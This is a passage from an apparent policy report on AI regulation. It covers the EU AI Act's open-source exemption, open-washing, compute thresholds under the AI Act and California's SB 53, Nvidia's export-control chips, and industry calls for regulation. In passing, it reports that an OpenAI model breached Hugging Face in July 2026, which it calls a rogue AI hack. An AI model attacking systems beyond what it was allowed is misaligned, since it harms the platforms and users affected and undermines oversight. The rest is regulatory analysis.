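The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because openness does not make them safe. Outsiders can study published weights, but that does not stop someone from using the model in a cyberattack, and the developer cannot block that person. Under Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are therefore not enough to excuse the developer. The developer must also notify the Commission of the model.

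A frontier developer gains little from the exemption, since its best models are likely to exceed the compute threshold. A small foreign company with a mid-sized model gains more, because it avoids both the paperwork and the cost of a European representative. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, the finished products built on models. According to Yew and colleagues, these systems are fully exempt unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's disclosure rules for products such as chatbots.

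### Open-washing and the tests for a licence

Open-washing means claiming the benefits of openness while withholding much of what makes it useful to others. Yew and colleagues list several ways to do it, including restrictive licences, sign-up forms and missing documentation. They also suggest that a company could publish a model that is too expensive for most others to run, or leave out the safety tools a European business would need in order to use the model. This would be avoision if the company met the wording of the exemption but contributed little to the research and competition the exemption was meant to encourage.

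Yew and colleagues wrote that the Act did not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published the month after their paper, filled much of this gap, although the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

Under the guidelines, a licence qualifies only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may require users to credit it or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may verify users for security if it does not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It may also restrict dangerous uses in proportion to the risk. It cannot limit the model to research or require a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users.

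Under the guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if it charges indirectly, either by offering the model only on its own website and showing advertisements there, or by requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than security. It can still sell optional support and premium versions.

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which it says has "limited commercial terms". The table shows how the guidelines apply to the clauses that Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, considers restrictive.

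| Clause | Commission's test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Products must display "Built with Muse" | Developers may require credit | Passes |
| Companies making over $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence to deploy the model | No payment or separate licence for use above a certain scale | Fails |
| Users must accept a policy on acceptable use | Safety restrictions must be proportionate and non-discriminatory | Depends on the policy |
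| The same terms cover outputs and modified versions | Only acceptable conditions may carry over to modified versions | Fails, because the revenue limit carries over |

The revenue limit alone disqualifies the licence, even though the licence allows internal research and applications. The older Llama licences had a similar problem, because they required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. The later of these also excluded EU developers from the multimodal models, which is hard to reconcile with a right of access for everyone.

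Muse Spark Open might not qualify even under a better licence. It uses 42 billion parameters to process each token, a word or part of a word. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

By this estimate, the model would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on roughly that many, so Muse Spark Open could well fall into the systemic-risk category, which the exemption does not cover.

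Meta's announcement accurately calls the model "open-weight" rather than open source. The charge of open-washing is stronger when a company uses a restricted model to argue for policies that favour open source. The model may be more open in practice than its licence allows, since Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. That does not help Meta under the AI Act, because the Commission looks at what the licence permits.

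### Meta, Mistral and OpenAI make the case

Meta has made the broadest argument for openness. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open models were safer because outsiders could examine them, and that they kept a few companies from holding too much power. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, which could steal them, and thought it would mainly deprive smaller companies and universities of access. A month later, he and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, wrote that fragmented regulation could prevent Europe from benefiting from open-source AI.

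Zuckerberg also acknowledged Meta's commercial interest. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's.

Mistral presented openness as a European alternative to a few closed American systems. It released its first model in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and argued that open development helped fight censorship and bias. While Mistral lobbied on the AI Act that autumn, Arthur Mensch argued that the law should regulate products. This argument suited an open-weight developer, which cannot supervise what every customer builds with its models.

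In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without its weights. It published the weights of the next version that July, but under a license limited to research and non-commercial use, which would fail the Commission's later test. In December 2025 it returned to the Apache 2.0 license for Mistral Large 3. When Lambert wrote in October 2026, Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but not released its weights.

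OpenAI was late to make this argument. In August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under the Apache 2.0 license. Altman said he wanted the world to build on open American AI that reflected democratic values. The Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention that January with an open-weight model, and the White House had called for leading American open models two weeks before OpenAI's release.

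OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed when it released the model two days after gpt-oss, and it did not argue that every model should be open. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. This kind of test suits an irreversible release because it measures what an attacker could do with the weights rather than how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

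### Meta closes its best models

By July 2025 Zuckerberg had become more cautious, writing that superintelligence, AI more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Llama 4's disappointing release that spring forced Meta to change its strategy, according to a Reuters report relayed in 观察者网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026). Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

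Meta then partly reversed course. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model for personal computers, under a "permissive" licence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. By the time it released Muse Spark Open in October, Meta had a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. According to its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, Meta kept Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

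Competition explains Meta's decisions better than a fixed belief in openness does. Meta published Llama when it did not sell models, and kept its best model closed once that model could compete with OpenAI's and Google's. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta returned to open models partly to regain momentum after falling behind its rivals.

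Safety could also explain much of this pattern, because the strongest model is likely to be the most dangerous one to publish. But Zuckerberg rejected a similar argument for closed models in 2024. If Meta now accepts that argument for Muse Wonder, it will find it harder to tell legislators that openness is always the safer choice.

Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside Muse Glimmer, which Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) calls his clearest effort yet to influence the future of AI policy and technology. He asked the United States to remove "hurdles" for American open models and opposed restricting access to foreign ones. He complained that American developers faced more limits on training data. He also defended distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, and wrote that people should be able to "learn from anything you can observe".

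Meta's licence is hard to reconcile with that principle. Its conditions cover the outputs of Muse Spark Open, and Lambert concludes that it is legally unclear whether other developers can safely use those outputs as training data. Critics called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving, according to Fortune (2026), though one of them, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thought Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI.

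### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies lead in open weights. Lambert estimated that, without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He ranked Muse Spark Open behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both released in the summer of 2026.

Open-weight releases weaken the case for some domestic rules. If a Chinese model that anyone can download already helps people find flaws in software, a ban on publishing an equally capable American model prevents little harm. Muse Spark Open probably gave attackers few abilities they could not already get from Kimi K3. This argument does not apply to a model well ahead of every open one, such as Muse Wonder, so a regulator has to compare each release with what is already available.

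Chinese developers are also harder to supervise. The AI Act covers any model they offer in the EU, but a Chinese company whose model qualifies for the open-source exemption does not need a European representative. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads its model to Hugging Face is the provider, so the AI Office cannot simply transfer the company's duties to Hugging Face.

The competitive argument against safety rules is weaker. Zuckerberg's complaints about training data and distillation concern copyright and the use of other companies' models, and relaxing a safety law would not address either. California's SB 53 does not prohibit open-weight releases. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese ones are released first.

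A government could instead restrict the use of Chinese models, but that would also hurt cybersecurity defenders. When an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to fight the attack because closed models came with restrictions on cybersecurity use, according to the Reuters report relayed by 观察者网.

### How to recognise a policy motive

Commercial reasons are often enough to explain an open-weight release. Researchers like to publish, so openness helps with recruitment. Outside developers improve the model and build tools that its owner can use. A company that makes money from advertising or cloud computing also benefits when AI models become cheap, because more people can use them with its main product. Yew and colleagues add that a large company may give models away to stop AI start-ups from threatening its position.

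Companies also use releases as political arguments, but that does not prove they published the models for that purpose. Zuckerberg's essay and Muse Glimmer appeared on the same day. Meta may have timed them together to strengthen its case in Washington, but it also had commercial reasons to release the model.

Internal documents in which a company justified a release by its effect on a bill would be the best evidence of a policy motive. Without them, a regulator could look for a release that made little commercial sense, or for a licence that a company had rewritten to meet an exemption. Meta, however, kept a revenue limit in the Muse Spark Open licence that appears to disqualify it from the exemption, so the exemption was probably not an important reason for the release.

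A change of behaviour after a law is settled would also be evidence that a developer used open releases to shape policy, but Mistral's case is ambiguous. It withheld the weights of its best model soon after the negotiations on the AI Act ended, as one would expect if openness had mainly been a lobbying position. But it had also just made a deal with Microsoft and needed revenue, and it later returned to an open licence. OpenAI's timing is also ambiguous. It announced its plan for an open-weight model in March 2025, months before the White House asked for one, but the plan also followed DeepSeek's success.

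The public benefits of an open-weight release do not depend on the company's motive for it. Researchers can examine and alter a published model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and they can repeat an experiment on the same version years later. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. Customers can switch suppliers and keep the same model, which limits what any one supplier can charge.

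These benefits justify an exemption from paperwork that mostly duplicates what the developer has published. They are a poor reason to waive safety tests for the most capable models, because nobody can recall a published model if outside researchers later find a dangerous ability in it.

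## Compute thresholds and models that fall below them

The AI Act and the state frontier laws identify the most capable models largely by training compute, so a developer whose model stays below the threshold avoids some or all of the duties meant for those models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below California's threshold. A company can stay below a threshold on purpose, or as a result of training models more efficiently.

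### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb used earlier for Meta's Muse Spark Open is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters go into the formula.

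Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This amount of compute is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of California's 10^26. The model would be subject to the AI Act's strictest duties for models, but SB 53 would not cover it.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and the useful operations each chip performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses both methods and suggests comparing their results to check what a developer declares.

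DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to check an estimate of its training compute. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip would have averaged 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, about a third of its maximum speed at the usual precision. That rate is realistic, so the compute estimate and the reported chip-hours support each other.

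Most frontier developers publish neither set of numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the UK and the former US reporting regime all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### What each law counts

Deciding which operations count towards a model's training compute is harder than adding them up. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. They also use existing models to write synthetic training data.

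SB 53's compute threshold covers operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore have trained a frontier model, although neither stage reached the threshold alone.

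The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under one of its recitals, this includes computation used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

| Use of computing power | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
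| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, under a recital | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate "teacher" model for distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Modification by another company | Modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Counts towards the model's total, but the modifier must itself use over 10^26 to be a frontier developer |
| Running the finished model for customers | Does not count | Does not count |

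The one-third rule comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. If the original model carries systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out how much compute its training took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

The EU and California can treat the same model differently. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The second company has used 57 percent of the original amount, so in the EU it becomes the provider of the modified model. In California, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. Neither company meets that definition, so on a literal reading the model would have no regulated developer.

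The European rule also has a gap. If the second company used 2 × 10^25 operations, it would stay under the one-third threshold and have no duties as a provider, even though its modification took twice the compute at which a new model is presumed risky. The original developer would keep its duties for the original model.

Distillation is a harder problem for both laws. A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model, but neither law expressly counts that compute toward the small model's total. Counting all of it would be excessive, because one strong model can produce training data for hundreds of small ones. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a simpler approach by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

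None of the thresholds that Ansari (2026) compares in *Beyond Training* covers inference, the running of a finished model. Users can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A law that counts only training compute treats the model the same however much computing power its operator uses for each answer.

### How a fixed threshold ages

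Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the amount needed after t years is then

10^26 ÷ 6^t.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall to 10^25 in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). After three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23, about one and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the drop to 10^25 would take about 25 months.

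A fixed threshold also covers more and more models, because frontier training compute doubles about every six months by Ansari's estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

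Experts therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They see compute as a way to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not as a measure of a particular level of capability. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, a tenth of California's.

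Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. If legislators want to watch the handful of leading models because nobody knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the size of training runs. If they are worried about a known ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as producing that ability takes less compute. A falling threshold would soon cover many small developers, and a regulator like the AI Office, with 36 people evaluating models, could not examine all of them.

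### Anthropic's disclosure and SB 53

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The post also quotes Anthropic as writing that many of the models used "considerably less".

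"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, guessed in a reply to the post that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 and that several Opus models did not. He had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so he had to lower his estimate considerably after the disclosure. If other outsiders made the same mistake, forecasts like Kumar and Manning's may also be too high.

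Under SB 53, a company that trains even one model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer, and how heavy its duties are depends on its revenue. Those duties apply mainly to its frontier models. For example, the law requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

Three imaginary companies illustrate the effect.

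| Largest model | Revenue | Status under SB 53 | Status of its models below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Large frontier developer | No transparency report required |
| 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Frontier developer with lighter duties | No transparency report required |
| 9 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Not a frontier developer | Law does not apply |

Anthropic probably resembles the first company. It published a compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, so it evidently expected the law to cover it, and Nesov's guess about Mythos and Fable supports the same conclusion. If so, California law still would not have required transparency reports for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic can publish safety reports for these models voluntarily, but the state could not fine it for stopping.

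The third company is the greater problem. It could train models as capable as some that advanced the frontier in 2026, sell them to millions of people and have no obligations under SB 53, however high its revenue. The legislature partly anticipated this, acknowledging in the law's findings (in the text on AGORA) that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. But legislators expected such models to come from smaller companies or to trail the leaders, and did not foresee that a leading developer's own frontier models might fall below the threshold.

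Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes this to the law's reliance on the compute threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). However, a lower threshold might not have been enough to cover the breach. SB 53 treats loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the breach of a software platform would have had to qualify in some other way.

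The disclosure has less effect in Europe. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is well above the EU's threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. But if legislators raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

### Efficiency, new methods or avoidance

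A capable model may fall below a compute threshold because its developer found a more efficient way to train it, changed where its capability comes from (for instance, by relying more on inference), or kept it small to avoid the rule. Only the last is a response to regulation, and a regulator who sees only the final compute figure cannot tell which reason applies.

The evidence for efficiency gains is strong. It includes the estimate by Ho and colleagues and a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama, more than eleven times the figure for V3. DeepSeek released V3 five months later, and its own tests put V3 ahead on most benchmarks. Part of the gain came from distilling one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, so the example reflects both ordinary efficiency and one of the gaps in the legal definitions.

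There is also good evidence that methods have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it examined as in the two before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though the timing does not establish the cause.

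Figures from Kaplan's article, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), allow a more direct comparison. They pair each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with a combined index of its capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

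OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, so the improvement must have come mostly after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored below both reasoning models. The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which counts toward the compute thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act, and how much came from longer reasoning at the time of use, which does not count.

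Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that lawmakers were assuming better models would come from larger pretraining runs. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that requires 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used more inference, through repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Heavy inference is expensive because the operator pays for it with every answer. This discourages a company from offering it to millions of customers, but not an attacker who needs to solve one hard problem once.

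No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has kept a model below a threshold to avoid an AI law. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it did not design its models to escape SB 53. The company recommended a threshold of 10^25, even though McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes its training is more efficient. It also disclosed figures that frontier developers normally keep secret, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. A company trying to avoid the law would have had little reason to do either.

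Developers also have little incentive to stay below the compute threshold, at least in California, where SB 53's duties and fines are too modest to justify giving up performance. The AI Act's duties are heavier, so a company whose model would only just cross 10^25 FLOP has more reason to stop training early.

Economists who study tax avoidance look for bunching, an unusually large number of people reporting incomes just below the threshold for a higher tax rate. A regulator could look for the same pattern in training compute. Several models at 9.5 × 10^24 operations and hardly any at 1.1 × 10^25 would be suspicious, especially if the pattern appeared only after the law passed. Models far below the threshold, like many of Anthropic's, would suggest efficiency. Nobody outside the companies can run this test, because too few developers publish their training compute.

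### Nvidia's chips for China

The best-documented case in the AI industry of designing a product around a regulatory threshold involves hardware. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its computing speed, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.

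Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. About a month later the company confirmed that it was selling a version for China, the A800, with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the computing speed unchanged. In 2023 it did much the same with the faster H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Computing speed, by the rule's measure | Data rate (GB/s) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
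|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

Nvidia openly told reporters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. An exporter is entitled to sell whatever a published limit permits. But the lower data rate mattered only when many chips worked together, and engineers could partly compensate for it. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using software that reduced the delays from moving data between chips.

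The government replied in October 2023 by dropping the data rate from the test. The new rule used computing speed and speed relative to the chip's size, so the A800 and the H800 needed licences. That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Nvidia nevertheless designed another chip for the new limits. The H20 scored 2,368 on the measure of computing speed, just under the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, this time without waiting to rewrite the general rule. Three months later it agreed to grant licences.

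It was easy to prove that Nvidia had designed chips to fall below the threshold, because it publishes its chips' specifications and sold the restricted and unrestricted versions at the same time. If a developer stopped training a model early to stay below a compute threshold, there would be no such pair to compare. The case also suggests that regulators need a quick way to respond, since the first chip stayed on sale for about a year and the second for several months before the rule changed. The Commission can designate individual models, a power similar to the use of a letter to require a licence for the H20. SB 53 gives California's officials no equivalent power.

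### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

No available trigger is both easy to apply before training and closely related to danger.

| Trigger | When a developer knows whether it is covered | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | Usually before training | Undercount its compute, or lobby over each adjustment |
| Capability test | After training | Test the model in a way that hides its best performance |
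| Pretraining loss | During or after pretraining | Change the text used for the measurement, or shift effort to reinforcement learning |
| Revenue | After the end of the year | Delay sales, or earn through a partner that it does not control |
| Research spending | When it sets its budget | Classify research costs as something else |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on evaluations to choose the precautions, and should update the threshold over time. The European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU AI Act, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for updating it automatically. SB 1047 would have let a California agency set new thresholds from 2027, according to the text on AGORA.

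SB 53 gives the executive less power. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Keeping the decision with elected legislators is defensible, since a small change in a threshold can determine whether the law applies to a company. But it also gives lobbyists an opportunity every year to influence the definitions, which could become outdated between reviews because the compute needed for a given capability may fall sixfold in a year.

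A relative threshold would adjust automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number would be manageable, but a developer could not easily tell whether it was covered, because the company with the largest run usually keeps its size secret. One much larger run could also exempt all other developers' models, even though they would be no safer than before.

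Capability tests measure what legislators care about. The AI Act already allows for them, since it can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities even if its compute is low. The tests' main weakness is that the result depends on the tester's effort. A company that wanted a low score could give the model few tools, little time to reason or poorly written instructions. An outside evaluator with full access reduces this problem but adds expense. No test can trigger a duty that applies before training, such as securing the model against theft while it is still being built.

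In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss figures since GPT-3.5. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms as well as the size of the run.

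Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows. According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its measured loss by altering its training mix or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each laboratory also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall, but not the values themselves. A single legal limit would therefore first require a shared test that nobody could train for.

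Company-level triggers avoid the question of which model counts. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year in either AI research spending or revenue from AI products. A company with an efficient model could meet several of these without training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

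Revenue is the easiest of these triggers to audit, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales surge in January does not become "large" until the following January. A trigger based on research spending would cover the laboratory sooner, but companies have some freedom in deciding what to call research, particularly when the same chips train new models and serve customers. It could also cover a bank or carmaker that spends heavily on AI but builds no frontier model, unless the law adds a test of what the company makes.

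Which companies a law covers depends on both the triggers it uses and how it combines them. SB 53 counts a company as a large developer only if it passes both the compute and the revenue test, so a company can avoid that status by failing either. If the law instead covered any company that had trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent $500 million a year on AI research, it would still cover a large developer efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. However, more companies would have to comply, including some whose models are not especially dangerous.

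California may make the threshold less important. A state report released in November 2026 recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A company could not avoid such standards by training a smaller model. But rules for every developer would revive the complaint from the SB 1047 campaign that regulation harms start-ups, and legislators would probably face pressure to exempt small companies, which would require another threshold.

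## Developers that ask for regulation

Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his industry on 16 May 2023, eight days before he threatened to take OpenAI out of the EU. Cheddar reported that he proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he also wanted tests before release, labelling and more global coordination. The law firm Pillsbury said that several senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the same hearing.

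OpenAI and its established rivals would have needed revocable licences for their best models. A newcomer, without OpenAI's revenue or its contacts in government, would have needed permission before selling its first competitive model. Rémi Bourgeot, an economist at The Conference Board, said Altman was winning over legislators while encouraging rules that "raise the bar for new entrants".

Congress did not create the agency, and Altman stopped asking for one. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he told senators the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". This change fits better with the theory that OpenAI adjusts its requests to what legislators want to hear than with the theory that Altman had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023, which would have given him more reason to ask for licences.

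### The federal release controls of June 2026

The federal government later imposed something close to licensing without a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

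Executives at frontier developers then told Politico that this improvised oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that they asked for a formal framework and that the industry had donated heavily to elect Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. The executives were anonymous, so it is hard to tell which of them had changed their minds. Anthropic had supported some regulation long before June.

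A formal rule would still require companies to submit their models, but it could also set a deadline for the government, criteria for its decision and a right of appeal. Rivals would get the same protection. A company that cannot predict when it may sell its product has trouble planning a launch or signing a large customer, so it could want such a rule even if it did not believe AI is dangerous. The companies got little predictability. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

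### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the same subject called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

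In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also expressed support, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia had a commercial interest too, since a slower industry might buy fewer of its chips.

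Only the first of Amodei's steps, giving outside evaluators access, bound Anthropic immediately. It did not bind rivals, and the rest of the plan depended on governments. Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received this access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations, though OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

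In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of METR's evaluators with bank examiners, because examiners are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

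In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) considers the concern for safety genuine but argues that a slowdown would also solve several business problems that rapid progress has created for the leading laboratories. Motive is therefore a poor guide for a regulator, because if a slower pace would both improve safety and increase Anthropic's profits, the company's support for it reveals little about which matters more to it.

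### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's November proposals

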